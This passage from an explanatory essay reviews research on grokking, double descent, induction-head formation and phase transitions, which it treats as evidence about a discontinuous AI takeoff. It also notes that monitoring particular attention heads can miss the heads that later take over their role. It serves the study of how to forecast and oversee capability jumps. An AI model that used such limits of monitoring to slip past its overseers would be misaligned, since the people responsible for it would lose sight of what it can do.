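The plateau appeared in almost all of the designs the researchers tried, but in two, which used an unusual kind of unit, the error started falling at once. The researchers also saw grokking when they trained networks repeatedly on a limited set of examples with weight decay.

### The conditions grokking needs

The parity calculation suggests why memorising can come first. The parts of a general solution are useful only in combination, so training initially does little to strengthen any one of them. A network can memorise its training examples without this coordination. Grokking also requires limited data and something that eventually makes the general solution preferable.

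Grokking occurs only within a fairly narrow range of training set sizes. In the experiments by Nanda and colleagues, networks grokked when they trained on 30–50% of the pairs. With 60% or more they generalised straight away, and with 10% or 20% they still had not generalised after 40,000 epochs. Addition modulo 401 never produced grokking, because each training set was either large enough for the network to learn the rule immediately or too small for it to learn the rule at all.

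Plentiful data removes the delay between memorising and generalising, but it does not always remove the jump. When the network had enough pairs, training loss and test loss fell sharply together. A one-layer network that learned to add five-digit numbers from a constant supply of new examples never grokked, but its loss still fell in a separate jump for each digit. Gopalani and Hu's network, which also saw fresh examples throughout, made a similar jump. Since these jumps can occur without grokking, Step 1 does not depend on it.

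Whether a network groks within the time available usually depends on regularisation. One experiment in *Do Flatter Minima Drive Better Generalization?* (2026) trained a one-layer transformer on addition modulo 113. All five runs with weight decay grokked. None of the five without any regularisation did, and their average accuracy on unseen pairs stayed at about 31%. But networks can grok without weight decay. Power and colleagues left it out of their famous division run to show how late generalisation could begin. Nanda and colleagues suspect that in such cases sudden instabilities during training happen to have the same effect as weight decay.

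Grokking is weaker or absent outside tidy arithmetic. *Omnigrok* (2022) produced it with handwritten digits, film reviews and molecules, but the effect was relatively weak and required a somewhat non-standard set-up. *Too Big to Think* (2025) trained a small transformer on addition and subtraction for 1.5 million steps. The model scored about 98% on the kinds of sums it had practised and 0% on the combination held out of training. This was a single run, so it shows only that long training does not always lead to grokking.

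### Predicting when a network will grok

Several papers from 2026 try to forecast when a network will grok.

Kataria (2026), in *Quantifying the Memorization-to-Generalization Transition*, took the most direct approach, which was to train networks under 384 combinations of settings and fit a formula to the results. The networks had no attention and learned either addition modulo 113 or division modulo 97. Of the 356 runs that finished, 297 generalised within 150,000 steps. Among these, the number of steps they needed was roughly proportional to

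H^(−0.27) × D^(−2.04) × η^(−0.50) × λ^(−0.64)

where H is the width of the network, D the fraction of the table it trains on, η the learning rate (the size of each adjustment to the weights) and λ the strength of weight decay. Doubling the data makes a network generalise about four times sooner, whereas doubling its width saves only about a sixth of the time. The formula accounts for 73% of the variation in the logarithm of the time, or 82% when it includes interactions between the settings.

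Some of these runs trained on as much as 97% of the table and generalised almost as soon as they memorised it, so the formula describes how long generalisation takes even without a long delay after memorisation. Kataria also conjectures that below a weight decay of about 1, networks cannot generalise however long they train. The evidence for such a strict boundary is poor, because some runs generalised with a tenth of that weight decay.

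Truong, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *The Norm-Separation Delay Law of Grokking*, start from theory instead. They treat the delay as the time that weight decay needs to shrink the large weights of the memorised solution down to the smaller weights of the general one. Up to a constant factor, their formula is

delay ≈ ln(V₁/V₂) ÷ (η × λ)

where V₁ and V₂ are the sums of the squared weights after memorising and after generalising. With a learning rate of 0.001, a weight decay of 1 and a tenfold difference between the sums, the delay is of the order of 2,300 steps.

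The researchers tested the formula on 293 runs, and it described the effects of weight decay and learning rate well. When they used it to predict a run's delay as soon as the network had finished memorising, their predictions were off by 35% on average. Their formula also disagrees with Kataria's. Under theirs, doubling the weight decay halves the delay, while under Kataria's it cuts the total time by only 36%. The two teams used different networks and measured different intervals, so both may be right about their own experiments, but neither formula has yet been shown to hold generally.

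A forecast can also come from watching the network itself. In a second paper, Truong, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *Spectral Entropy Collapse as a Phase Transition in Delayed Generalisation*, measured how evenly a network uses the space in which it represents its inputs. The network described each input by 128 numbers, which can vary in 128 independent directions. If pₖ is the share of the total variation along direction k, the spectral entropy is

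−(p₁ ln p₁ + p₂ ln p₂ + … + p₁₂₈ ln p₁₂₈) ÷ ln 128

This entropy is 1 if the network uses all of the directions equally and 0 if it uses only one. In a one-layer transformer learning addition modulo 97, entropy started at around 0.78, the value for 44 equally used directions, and had fallen to 0.609 on average, the value for 19, by the time the network generalised. In all ten runs, entropy fell markedly before the network generalised, with an average lead of 1,020 steps. When the researchers intervened to keep entropy high, grokking took about 5,000 steps longer than the usual 14,360.

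The reported average forecasting error of about 3% comes from the last measurement before each run grokked, when little was left to forecast. Over whole runs, the median error was 21%, and a forecast for a single run had a margin of about ±6,000 steps.

Entropy has two further problems as a warning sign. Its critical value varies with the task, so a forecaster has to watch some networks grok before making predictions about others. Entropy also fell in simpler networks that never generalised, where it would have given false alarms.

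Tiny details can decide whether a run groks. Ootani (2026), in *Grokking Is Conditional and Fragile*, trained a transformer with 11,856 weights many times on small sums, and counted a run as having grokked if it got at least 70% of unseen cases right. On addition modulo 10, 20% of runs grokked without weight decay and 90% with a weight decay of 0.1. None grokked with a weight decay of 1, which was too strong for the network to learn anything.

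Ootani then changed only the order in which the computer added numbers, by running the same calculation on four processor threads instead of one. Computers round after each addition, so the order can affect the last digits of the result. Out of 300 random starts, 49 switched between grokking and not grokking, but the number that grokked only rose from 74 to 81. Switching from an ordinary processor to a graphics chip changed the outcome for 19 of 100 starts, while the number that grokked went from 86 to 85.

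So a forecaster could have predicted the success rate to within a few percentage points, but not the outcome of any particular run. Single runs had misled Ootani several times. One task that combined two multiplications and an addition looked impossible because the network failed in all ten runs when trained on about 8% of the possible cases. With 40% of the cases, it learned the task almost perfectly. These networks also memorised only slightly before they generalised, so they are a better example of how fragile abrupt learning can be than of a long delay.

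### Grokking in language models

Researchers have found milder versions of grokking in pretraining, the long first stage in which a language model learns to predict text, even though the model rarely sees the same text twice.

In *Grokking in LLM Pretraining?*, Li, Fan and Zhou (2025) studied ten saved copies of OLMoE, a language model with 7 billion weights. They grouped passages from the training data by when the model settled on a low loss for them, and test questions by when the model began to answer them consistently. They then matched groups of passages with groups of questions on similar material. In the pairs they show, the model began to answer the questions well only after its loss on the related passages had stopped falling, and the delay was longer for passages it learned later. They call this local grokking, because it happened at different times for different subjects. They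 did not find global grokking, in which a model first memorises most of its data and then improves on most tests together.

Their method makes the jumps look sharper than they are. If researchers group questions by when a model starts getting them right, every group will show a sharp improvement at that point, even if the model's overall score is rising steadily. Muckatira, Shivagunde and colleagues (2026) point out in *A Pre-Training Analogue of Grokking in Language Models* that the earlier team also gave each saved copy some extra training before testing it, so it is unclear how much of the pattern came from pretraining.

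To avoid these problems, Muckatira and colleagues trained their own models, with 35 to 130 million weights, and tested them on pairs of sentences that differed in one point of grammar. They separated the pairs whose key phrase had appeared word for word in the training text from the rest. On five grammatical rules, the models reached 80% accuracy on the familiar phrases before the unfamiliar ones. On a sixth, there was no delay.

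This is a real gap between recognising examples and applying a rule, and the researchers checked that random splits of the sentences would rarely produce one as large. But the effect is much smaller than classic grokking. The whole experiment lasted 2,000 steps, and the same rules may have appeared many times in other phrases during training. The researchers also chose rules that the models would learn neither too early nor too late to measure a delay.

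Other evidence suggests that memorising and generalising overlap in language models. *Don't Forget! Decomposing the Training Dynamics of Memorization in Language Models* (2026) found that much of the memorising in Pythia happened before its scores on a grammar test first levelled off, at around step 10,000. Generalisation can also get worse with more training. *Generalization Dynamics of LM Pre-training* (2026) found that OLMo 3, a model with 32 billion weights, generalised consistently better after 4.5 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words) than after 4.9 trillion. A language model seems to move back and forth between memorised patterns and more general ones, whereas a network that has grokked addition has a complete solution, and further training does little to move it away from that solution.

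The evidence for step 1 is therefore good. Several kinds of small network go from failing at a task to succeeding at it within a small part of their training, whether or not they memorised the answers first. Grokking provides little evidence for step 2, because nobody has found a large language model that groks as a whole.

### Double descent

In double descent, a model's error on new data falls as the model grows, rises to a peak, and then falls again. The peak comes near the interpolation threshold, the size at which a model is just large enough to fit its training data exactly. The second fall is surprising because statisticians traditionally expected the error to keep rising once a model was big enough to fit the random noise in its training data.

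Neural networks are not needed to produce it. Least squares, the standard way to fit a straight line, is enough. Suppose there are n examples, each described by p features, and the quantity to predict is a weighted sum of the features plus random noise with variance σ². Least squares chooses the p weights that make the squared errors on the examples as small as possible. If the features are independent random numbers drawn from a standard bell curve, the noise in the training data adds the following amount to the average squared error on new cases:

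- σ²p/(n − p − 1) when p is less than n − 1
- σ²n/(p − n − 1) when p is more than n + 1

With n = 100 and σ² = 1, the formulas give:

| Features (p) | Calculation | Error due to noise |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 50/49 | 1.02 |
| 90 | 90/9 | 10 |
| 98 | 98/1 | 98 |
| 110 | 100/9 | 11.1 |
| 200 | 100/99 | 1.01 |

At 99, 100 and 101 features, the average error is infinite. This is because least squares estimates the effect of each combination of features by dividing by how much that combination varies in the examples, and when there are nearly as many features as examples, some combination hardly varies. If its variation is 0.01, a noise of 1 becomes an error of 100 in the estimated weight.

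Beyond the threshold, many different sets of weights fit the examples perfectly, and the usual choice is the set with the smallest weights. As the number of features increases, this solution can spread the noise across more of them, so the noise distorts each prediction less. The total error also includes noise in the new cases and whatever the model has failed to learn about the true relationship, so the table alone doesn't show whether 200 features are better than 50.

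The formulas also imply that extra data can make a model worse. With the number of features fixed at 100, increasing the number of examples from 50 to 98 raises the error due to noise from about 1 to 98, because it brings the model closer to the threshold.

Neural networks behave in a similar way. In 2019, Preetum Nakkiran and colleagues trained image classifiers of many widths, often after deliberately mislabeling some of the training pictures. The error on new pictures peaked near the width at which the networks could just fit the training set, then fell again. The researchers also found peaks in error as training went on and as they added data.

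In Power and colleagues' division run, the test loss went through a double descent of this kind over training time, rising from about step 100 to step 100,000 before falling for a second time. Throughout the rise, the network got nearly all unseen cases wrong while becoming more confident in its mistakes. Guessing evenly among 97 answers gives a loss of 4.6, and giving the right answer a one-in-a-million chance gives a loss of 13.8, but accuracy is close to zero in both cases. The rise and fall in loss is therefore separate from the moment when the network learns to divide.

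Regularisation can flatten the peak. Ridge regression, a version of least squares that penalises large weights, replaces division by the variation s with multiplication by s/(s² + λ), where λ is the strength of the penalty. With s = 0.01 and λ = 0.01, noise of 1 causes an error of about 1 instead of 100. In 2020, Nakkiran and colleagues proved that the best penalty removes the peak in certain linear models, so that error falls steadily as the model or the dataset grows. They found that a well-tuned penalty could also reduce or remove the peak in neural networks.

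Double descent is a reason for caution about extrapolation. Someone who had measured the error at 50, 90 and 98 features would wrongly expect a very large error at 200. But the steep fall in error after the peak mostly reverses the steep rise before it. In the example, the error due to noise starts at 1.02 and ends at 1.01. Researchers can also roughly predict the size at which the peak occurs, and they can often remove it by tuning the penalty. A discontinuous takeoff would require a capability to rise far above its earlier trend, and recovery from a temporary peak in error gives no reason to expect that.

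## How does in-context learning appear in language models?

A model learns in context when it uses earlier text in its prompt to predict later text better, without any change to its weights. In-context learning is the best-studied test of step 2, the claim that large models acquire skills abruptly. Much of this ability appears within a short stretch of training, even in a model with 13 billion weights, and researchers understand a good deal about the circuit that seems to produce it.

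### Completing a repeated surname

The circuit consists of two attention heads in different layers. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022) shows its effects on the first paragraph of *Harry Potter*, where "The Dursleys" appears several times. The paper's models read the phrase as four tokens, say "The", "D", "urs" and "leys". Suppose these are tokens 1 to 4 of a text and the phrase begins again at token 41. After reading "urs" at token 43, the model has to predict the next token.

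1. In an earlier layer, a previous-token head attends from each position to the one before it and copies across which token is there. Position 4, which holds "leys", now also carries the information that "urs" came before it.
2. In a later layer, the induction head compares the current token, "urs", with the information stored at every earlier position. Position 4 matches, so the head attends to it.
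3. The induction head copies "leys" from position 4 into the prediction, which raises the probability of that token.

A single head can't do this. Its attention to a token depends only on that token and the current one, and "leys" is represented the same way whatever came before it until another head adds that information. A transformer therefore normally needs at least two layers to form an induction circuit.

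The method works for any tokens, so researchers identify induction heads by feeding a model a random sequence twice and checking which heads attend to the right place during the repeat. The heads' method can also lead to wrong predictions. The paragraph has "Mrs Dursley" twice before it first mentions "Mrs Potter", and models became worse at predicting "Potter" there once they had induction heads.

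### A bump in the loss curve

Olsson and colleagues studied 34 transformers, including some with one to six layers and a series of larger models with 13 million to 13 billion weights. To measure in-context learning, they compared the loss on the 50th token of a passage with the loss on the 500th, which has much more text before it.

The difference was below 0.15 until the models had trained on about 2.5 billion tokens. By about 5 billion it had reached roughly 0.4, where it stayed for the rest of training. A difference of 0.4 means a model typically gives the right token about 1.5 times as much probability late in a passage as early in it. Induction heads formed while the difference was rising, a period that was perhaps 1–2% of training for the large models.

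The change was big enough to leave a small bump in the overall training loss, the only place where the curve did not flatten steadily. This is unusual, because learning a skill such as arithmetic affects too few tokens to visibly change the overall loss. The one-layer models had no bump, no induction heads and little in-context learning.

After the transition, a two-layer model had nearly the same score as the model with 13 billion weights. Larger models predicted better throughout a passage, but they gained most of their advantage within the first ten tokens. GPT-3's ability to do new tasks from a few examples improved greatly with size, so it must depend on more than this transition.

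The shape of the curve is also less certain for the larger series. The researchers saved those models at doubling intervals, so the four smallest sizes in that series have copies at about 2.1, 4.3 and 8.6 billion tokens, and only one of these falls within the window. They saved each of the small models 200 times, which makes those models much better evidence that the change was abrupt.

### Which evidence is causal?

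Induction heads and in-context learning could appear together without one causing the other. To test this, Olsson and colleagues changed the attention mechanism so that a single head could use a blend of each token and the one before it. If induction heads are responsible, this change should let one-layer models learn from context. It did, and models with more layers made the transition earlier than usual.

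The researchers also removed attention heads from trained small models and measured what was lost, repeating this more than 50,000 times across different heads and stages of training. In models made only of attention layers, almost all in-context learning came from induction heads. Most transformers also have feed-forward layers, which process each position separately, and there the case is harder to make. Olsson and colleagues rated their own evidence as follows:

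| Models | Induction heads contribute | They account for most of it |
|---|---|---|
| Small, attention only | Strong, causal | Strong, causal |
| Small, with feed-forward layers | Strong, causal | Medium, causal |
| Large | Medium, correlational and mechanistic | Medium, correlational |

The researchers did not remove heads from the large models, but in the largest one they found heads that copied random sequences and also did something more abstract, such as matching words across English, French and German. These examples make it plausible that induction heads account for much of the in-context learning in large models, but other circuits that span several layers might form at the same time and account for more of it.

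*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of research on the inner workings of models, points out that removing a head from a finished model shows only that the model needs the head at that stage, not that in-context learning developed because the head formed. The experiment with blended tokens is better evidence on that point, because changing when the circuit could form also changed when in-context learning appeared.

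"In-context learning" has two meanings. Olsson and colleagues measured how much earlier text helps prediction in general, while people were excited about GPT-3 because it could learn tasks from examples. *Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads in Language Model Pretraining* (Aoyama, Wilcox and Schneider, 2026) cites a 2025 study by Yin and Steinhardt that traced learning from examples to a different set of heads. If that is right, the abrupt formation of induction heads doesn't show that this more useful ability also appeared abruptly.

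### Why the circuit forms after a wait

The information that a previous-token head adds is of no use to an induction head that doesn't yet exist, and an induction head has nothing to match without it. The weights in the parity task depended on one another in the same way, and the mathematics is simpler with two parts than with three. Let a and b be the strengths of the two parts, and let the circuit work perfectly when the product ab is 1. The loss is

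(1 − ab)²/2

Training changes each strength in the direction that reduces the loss, at a rate equal to the slope:

da/dt = b(1 − ab)

db/dt = a(1 − ab)

So each part grows at a rate proportional to the strength of the other. If both start at 0.01, each grows at a rate of about 0.01. If b were already 1, a would grow about a hundred times faster. When the two strengths are equal, their product u = ab obeys

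du/dt = 2u(1 − u)

The solution is a logistic curve with a steepness of 2. Starting from u = 0.0001, the product takes about 3.5 units of time to reach 0.1 and another 2.2 to reach 0.9. If it starts at one hundred-millionth instead, reaching 0.1 takes about 8.1 units, but the rise from 0.1 to 0.9 still takes 2.2.

The product rises no faster than one part would if it learned alone. If b is fixed at 1 and a starts at 0.01, a reaches 0.1 almost at once and then takes 2.2 units of time to reach 0.9, exactly as long as the product took. The rise looks sudden mainly because multiplying the parts adds a plateau before it.

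*Exact solutions to the nonlinear dynamics of learning* (2013) derived this curve for deep linear networks, whose layers only multiply and add. The formula also fitted more realistic networks reasonably well on the task studied, although according to the paper, the fit probably depends on the task.

Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues (2024), in *What needs to go right for an induction head?*, tested the idea on real induction circuits. They trained two-layer transformers on sequences containing two pictures of handwritten characters, each followed by a label, and then one of the pictures again, which the network had to label. Labels changed at random between sequences, so the network could get the answer only from earlier in the same sequence.

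The network first learned to choose between the two labels in the sequence and stayed at 50% accuracy for a while. Then its accuracy rose quickly to 99.99% as induction heads formed. To find out which parts of the circuit had delayed this rise, the researchers repeated the training with some parts fixed in working form from the start.

When they supplied the output of a previous-token head, the transition lasted about 75,000 steps instead of 200,000. When they supplied everything needed to find the matching picture, the network learned to copy the label along a smooth curve with no plateau. When they supplied the copying as well as the previous-token head, it learned the matching fairly smoothly too. So the delay came from three interacting parts, and the network could learn each one much faster when the others were in place.

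This also explains why the whole transition came later when there were more kinds of picture, which made matching harder to learn, or more labels, which made copying harder. The experiment is small and artificial, but it is the closest thing to a direct demonstration that abrupt learning can come from learning the parts gradually.

When a model trains on ordinary text, the parts may not grow together as they do in the equation. *Differentiation and Specialization of Attention Heads via the Refined Local Learning Coefficient* (Wang, Hoogland and colleagues, 2025) describes a two-layer language model that first learned common pairs of tokens, then longer common phrases. It then formed previous-token heads, followed by induction heads. Someone who knew this order could have used the previous-token heads as a sign that induction heads might follow.

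An unusual batch of data does not seem to trigger the change either. *Mechanistic Data Attribution* (2026) traced which training examples most helped induction heads form and found them spread evenly over the run. The heads kept developing even when the researchers hid 95% of the examples in the 100 steps around the jump. As in the equation, the influence of many ordinary examples builds up before the result becomes visible.

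### Grammar heads in BERT

Other structures besides induction heads also form quickly when a model trains on ordinary text. BERT is a language model that learns by filling in hidden words, using the text on both sides. Some of its heads come to link grammatically related words, such as a verb and its object.

*Sudden Drops in the Loss* (Chen, Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues, 2023) describes training BERT from three random starts. In each run, the loss dropped steeply between about steps 20,000 and 30,000. As the drop began, the attention heads suddenly became much better at picking out grammatically related words. Soon afterwards, the model suddenly became better at telling grammatical sentences from ungrammatical ones. The jumps remained when the researchers used continuous measures instead of counting right and wrong answers.

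The researchers then penalized the model for attending to grammatically related words. When the penalty applied throughout training, the model never developed its more complex grammatical abilities and performed worse overall. This is stronger evidence than removing attention heads after training, because it shows that the model needed the attention pattern in order to learn.

Rewarding the pattern throughout training helped early on but made the model worse later. Penalising it for only the first 3,000 steps produced a better model, though the advantage faded with longer training. BERT may have learned a simple grammatical strategy so quickly that it did not learn other useful ones. An abrupt improvement can therefore move a model towards an adequate solution rather than the best one available.

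### One prompt in Pythia

In experiments by Baherwani and colleagues, Pythia models had to finish a repeated list of numbers. *Why Language Model Capabilities Emerge Randomly* (2026), an article about this work, reports that the probability of the right number jumped from near zero to about 0.6 in one run of the model with 410 million weights. Probability is a continuous measure, so the jump cannot come from a pass-or-fail scoring threshold.

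The researchers took the model saved just before the jump and replaced the attention patterns of some heads with those from the copy saved just after it, leaving everything else unchanged. Replacing the patterns of only two heads recovered most of the improvement. One of these heads attended to the previous token and the other to the number that the model should copy. The earlier model could already do most of the other computation the task required, but it was attending to the wrong positions.

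Other tasks gave similar results, including one where the model had to work out which of two people a sentence referred to. Replacing more patterns, up to 16, usually helped more, so the skill depended on more than one or two heads.

Longer inputs can make the right pattern much harder to find. The researchers trained small transformers to predict rows of coloured cells, in which each cell's next colour depended only on three neighbouring cells. Longer rows produced longer training plateaus, and with 512 cells the networks made no progress in 10,000 steps. When they pushed the networks' attention towards the right cells, the plateau shrank to about 100 steps for every row length.

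There are two reasons to be cautious about the sharpness of the Pythia jump. First, saved copies of the model were 1,000 steps apart, which is under 1% of the run but still about 2 billion tokens, so the shape of the curve between them is unknown. Second, the graph follows a single prompt. Different prompts for the same task jumped at different times, so a model's average score on many such prompts would rise more gradually. The experiments also cover only simple tasks and models with fewer than a billion weights.

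### Features that form before the loss falls

In both BERT and Pythia, the internal change was fairly abrupt. In *Quiet Feature Learning in Algorithmic Tasks*, Naidu, Wang and colleagues (2025) looked for earlier signs of progress. They trained transformers on ten tasks with known solution methods, such as binary addition and searching a network of connected points. The models had a modern language-model design but saw no ordinary text. They saw each example at most once, so grokking could not explain their jumps in performance.

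The study included 18,544 training runs. On six of the tasks, the loss barely changed or fell slowly over a wide range of computing budgets, then fell rapidly. The researchers tested whether a simple formula could be used to recover intermediate results from the models' internal activity during the slow period. On the addition task, for example, the formula often recovered the carry, the 1 that passes to the next column, before the models got any better at adding. The researchers call such results "quiet features".

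To check that the models used these features, the researchers erased them and compared the drop in accuracy with the drop from erasing a random direction in the model's internal activity. Erasing the carry lowered accuracy by an extra 41 percentage points for 16-digit binary numbers, 50 for 32-digit numbers and 75 for 64-digit numbers. Erasing the information about one of the numbers being added made no difference with 16 digits but lowered accuracy by 93 points with 32.

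Quiet features could in principle warn someone of a jump, but only if they already know which intermediate steps to look for, as with Nanda's addition circuit. The models learned other features only while the loss was falling or afterwards, so even someone looking for the right steps might get no warning.

### Predicting when induction heads will appear

For induction heads, researchers can now forecast the transition before training begins. Aoyama and colleagues trained small models while varying the number of passages in each training step, B, and the number of tokens in each passage, C. They found that induction heads begin to form after about

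574,000 × B^0.63 × C^0.38 tokens

With 16 passages of 1,024 tokens in each step, this puts the transition at about 46 million tokens, or 2,800 steps. With 512 such passages, it puts the transition at about 410 million tokens, but only 780 steps. With larger batches, the transition therefore comes after fewer steps but more tokens, which helps explain why earlier studies placed it anywhere from 64 million to 3 billion tokens.

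The predictions had a correlation of 0.986 with the observed onsets, and three random starts gave similar results in the settings where the researchers compared them. Model size made no significant difference from 50 million to 7 billion weights. The team only trained models of up to 350 million weights itself, so it used a Pythia model for the 7-billion-weight case.

The training data must also contain enough repetition to make copying useful. Induction heads did not form when passages had 16 tokens or fewer. In another experiment, about a tenth of the tokens were repeats of an earlier token in the passage. The heads formed when the token after the repeat matched the token after the earlier occurrence at least 30% of the time, but not when it matched only 10% or 20% of the time.

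This forecast is far better than any available for most skills. Researchers could make it because they already knew what an induction head was and could watch it form in many training runs that used little compute. Number copying, a closely related skill, appeared at widely different times in Pythia models of the same size with different random starts. A precise forecast for one circuit doesn't give researchers a general way to predict when a model will gain another, let alone which skills it will gain that no one has thought to test.

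The circuit also keeps changing after it forms. In *When Do Attention Circuits Form?*, Xu (2026) followed three models that use about a billion weights for each token. Two-thirds of the heads in each final induction circuit had appeared within the first 0.3–2% of training. But the heads that passed the test when the circuit first formed overlapped with the final ones by only about a third. In OLMoE, the two strongest early heads later almost completely stopped performing induction, while other heads began to perform it. A model can therefore keep an ability while the heads responsible for it change, so monitoring particular heads could miss their replacements.

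Xu also found a possible early sign of induction heads. The output of the strongest induction head in one Pythia model became much more varied at about 0.5 billion training tokens, but the head showed clear induction behaviour only in the copy saved at 6.3 billion. Many other kinds of head show the same increase in variety, so it may be a sign that a head is beginning to specialise, but it can't be used to tell what the head will do.

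### Frontier models

Step 2 is therefore well supported for some simple skills in ordinary language models, and the evidence from induction heads extends to models with 13 billion weights. Frontier models, the most capable ones, are far larger, and their developers rarely publish detailed training curves or the copies saved during training. Outsiders do not know whether skills such as long-term planning develop in these models through one circuit or many small improvements.

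Even open models often have no public copies from the most informative period of training. Aoyama and colleagues note that the first public copy of OLMo had already trained on 4 billion tokens, probably too late to catch the start of the induction transition. OLMoE's first public copy came at 20 billion tokens, in a run of about 5 trillion. A window of 2.5 to 5 billion tokens would fall within the first 0.1 percent of that run and close before the first public copy.

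## How sudden are these changes, and are they phase transitions in the physicist's sense?

A graph's scale can make a jump look sudden. A commenter on *Why I Think Abrupt AI Takeoff* raised this objection and put the start of grokking at roughly 3% of the way through the best-known run. It was nearer 10% by Power and colleagues' figures, but the objection works with either number. On a logarithmic axis from step 1 to step 1,000,000, every tenfold increase gets the same width, so step 30,000 (3%) appears three-quarters of the way across and step 100,000 (10%) appears five-sixths of the way.

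### One curve on two axes

Suppose a network's accuracy at step t of a million-step run is 1 / (1 + (300,000/t)⁴), an invented curve with the usual S shape.

| Step | Accuracy | Position on a linear axis | Position on a logarithmic axis |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 1% | 10% | 83% |
| 200,000 | 16% | 20% | 88% |
| 300,000 | 50% | 30% | 91% |
| 400,000 | 76% | 40% | 93% |
| 600,000 | 94% | 60% | 96% |
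| 1,000,000 | 99% | 100% | 100% |

Accuracy climbs from 10% to 90% while the number of training steps triples, from about 173,000 to 520,000. That climb takes up 35% of the graph's width when the step axis is linear, but only 8% when it is logarithmic.

A logarithmic axis exaggerates late jumps, but it also hides how quick early ones are. If the same climb took place between steps 1,000 and 3,000, it would still fill 8% of the logarithmic graph but only 0.2% of the linear one. The objection is right about the famous grokking graph, but it doesn't rule out abrupt learning in general, because induction heads and Pythia's number copying both appeared within a small part of a training run, even on continuous measures.

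### From letters to words in 600 steps

Hong and Hong (2025), in *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models*, looked for a jump over raw training steps in a model trained on ordinary text. They trained a transformer with 3.6 million weights to predict Shakespeare one character at a time, running 600 steps from each of five random starts. At intervals they had the model generate text, and they counted a word as correct if it appeared in the training text.

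The average length of the correct words stayed near 1.5 letters and then rose along an S-shaped curve to about 2.5, while the loss curve showed no jump. At step 150 the model mostly produced single letters and broken fragments, but by step 350 its most common outputs included "you", "the" and "and". Hong and Hong centre the change on steps 230–250, about 3% of the run, although the number of different correct words grew fastest over steps 250–400, a quarter of the run.

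This is reasonable evidence that a model's output can change quickly on a linear axis. The evidence for a phase transition is weaker. For their main statistic, Hong and Hong cut the text into windows of 21 words, count the correct words in each, and divide the variance of the counts by their mean. This ratio is 1 for rare events scattered at random and lower for evenly spread ones. For correct words it started near 1 and fell, while for incorrect words it started low and rose towards 1. They interpret this swap as the model reorganising how it builds words.

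But a window of 21 words can hold at most 21 correct ones. If each word independently has a chance p of being correct, the statistic equals 1 − p for correct words and p for incorrect ones. If a model went from 10% correct to 80% correct, the statistic would fall from 0.9 to 0.2 for correct words and rise from 0.1 to 0.8 for incorrect ones. The swap could therefore just reflect that the model got more words right.

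The number of different incorrect words also peaked near step 250, then collapsed. Hong and Hong suggest that the model had to cross a barrier between two stable states, getting worse before it got better. A more mundane explanation is that longer strings offer more ways to be wrong, since there are 26 possible one-letter strings, 676 two-letter strings and 17,576 three-letter strings. Hong and Hong trained only one size of model and leave the standard test for a physicist's phase transition to future work.

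### What physicists mean

A phase transition in the strict sense is a singularity in some average property of a system, such as the density of water, as a control parameter such as temperature or volume changes. *Grokking as a First Order Phase Transition in Two Layer Networks* (Rubin, Seroussi and Ringel, 2023) explains that the underlying laws are smooth, so a singularity can appear only in a very large system, where a great many parts act together.

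A simple model shows how. A system with d parts can be in state A or state B. Let x measure how far the control parameter has moved past the point where the two states are equally favourable. Each part adds x to the advantage of B, so the odds in favour of B are e^(dx) to 1, and

probability of B = 1 / (1 + e^(−dx))

This is the logistic curve again, with steepness equal to the number of parts, d. The climb from 10% to 90% is about 0.44 wide with ten parts and 0.0044 wide with a thousand. A glass of water has about 10²⁵ molecules, so its transition would be too narrow to measure. This is a phase transition because the curve approaches a true step as d grows.

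Physicists call the transition first-order if the property itself jumps, as the density of water does when it boils. In a continuous transition, the property doesn't jump, but its fluctuations grow without limit, as in a magnet at the temperature where it loses its magnetism. A change that stays equally gradual however large the system gets is a crossover, not a phase transition.

Rubin and colleagues derived a first-order transition for two simple networks, one learning modular addition and the other a cubic function. With little data, the weights of every unit fluctuate around values that don't reflect the rule. At a threshold amount of data, the weights of some units shift to values that reflect the rule while the rest fluctuate as before, like droplets forming in vapour. With more data, the weights of all the units reflect the rule.

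So a strict phase transition is possible in a neural network, at least in a theoretical limit where its inputs, units and examples all become very numerous. But the control parameter is the amount of data, the noise or the width of the network. The theory describes networks that have already trained until their average behaviour stops changing, so it doesn't predict how fast a single network gets there. Its main approximation also removes the gap between training and test performance, which is the most distinctive feature of grokking.

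### Testing for a transition by changing the size

Nobody can build an infinite system, so physicists study how a change varies across finite ones. The method, finite-size scaling, has a fixed order:

1. Choose a measure of size and an "order parameter", a quantity that is low on one side of the suspected transition and high on the other.
2. Vary the control parameter at several sizes, and check that the order parameter rises more steeply in larger systems.
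3. Calculate a ratio that doesn't depend on the order parameter's units, and check that the curves for different sizes cross at about the same point.
4. Check that the largest fluctuations keep growing with size instead of levelling off.
5. Only then ask whether the transition is first-order or continuous.

The usual ratio for step 3 is the Binder cumulant, 1 − ⟨m⁴⟩ / (3⟨m²⟩²), where m is the order parameter and angle brackets denote averages. In a hot magnet, the magnetisation m varies around zero along a bell curve, for which ⟨m⁴⟩ is three times ⟨m²⟩², so the ratio is 0. In a cold magnet, m has a nearly fixed strength in one direction or the other, and the ratio is 2/3. Larger magnets come closer to these values, so the curves of the ratio against temperature for magnets of different sizes cross at the transition.

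Bi, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Grokking as a Falsifiable Finite-Size Transition*, applied this method to a two-layer transformer learning addition modulo p. They used p as the size and the share of the addition table in the training set as the control parameter. Their order parameter is the natural logarithm of the ratio between the variation in the network's internal activity along its five strongest directions and the variation along all the others. It is 0 if the five directions hold half of the variation and about 4.6 if they hold 99%.

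The first experiment covered 13 primes from 53 to 251 and ten training shares (the percentage of the table used for training), with 50 random starts for each combination, or 6,500 runs. The order parameter rose more steeply for larger primes, and the curves of the ratio crossed at a training share of about 39%. In a second experiment, with six primes up to 397 and closely spaced shares, the curves crossed at about 42%, and the spread between crossings fell from 5.7 percentage points to 1.9.

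For step 4, Bi and colleagues fitted two formulas to the largest fluctuations, one that grows as a power of p and one that levels off. The power law fit better by 11.4 points on a standard scale for comparing models in the first experiment and by 16.8 in the second, which correspond to relative likelihoods of about 300 to 1 and 4,400 to 1. However, the second comparison used only six data points, and the largest prime was only about seven times the smallest. The researchers also tried just one formula that levels off, so the fluctuations could still level off at larger sizes than they tested.

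The researchers could not settle step 5. The ratio turned negative for the two largest primes, which hints at a first-order transition. But near such a transition, some of the 50 runs should end up in one state and the rest in the other, and they found no such split.

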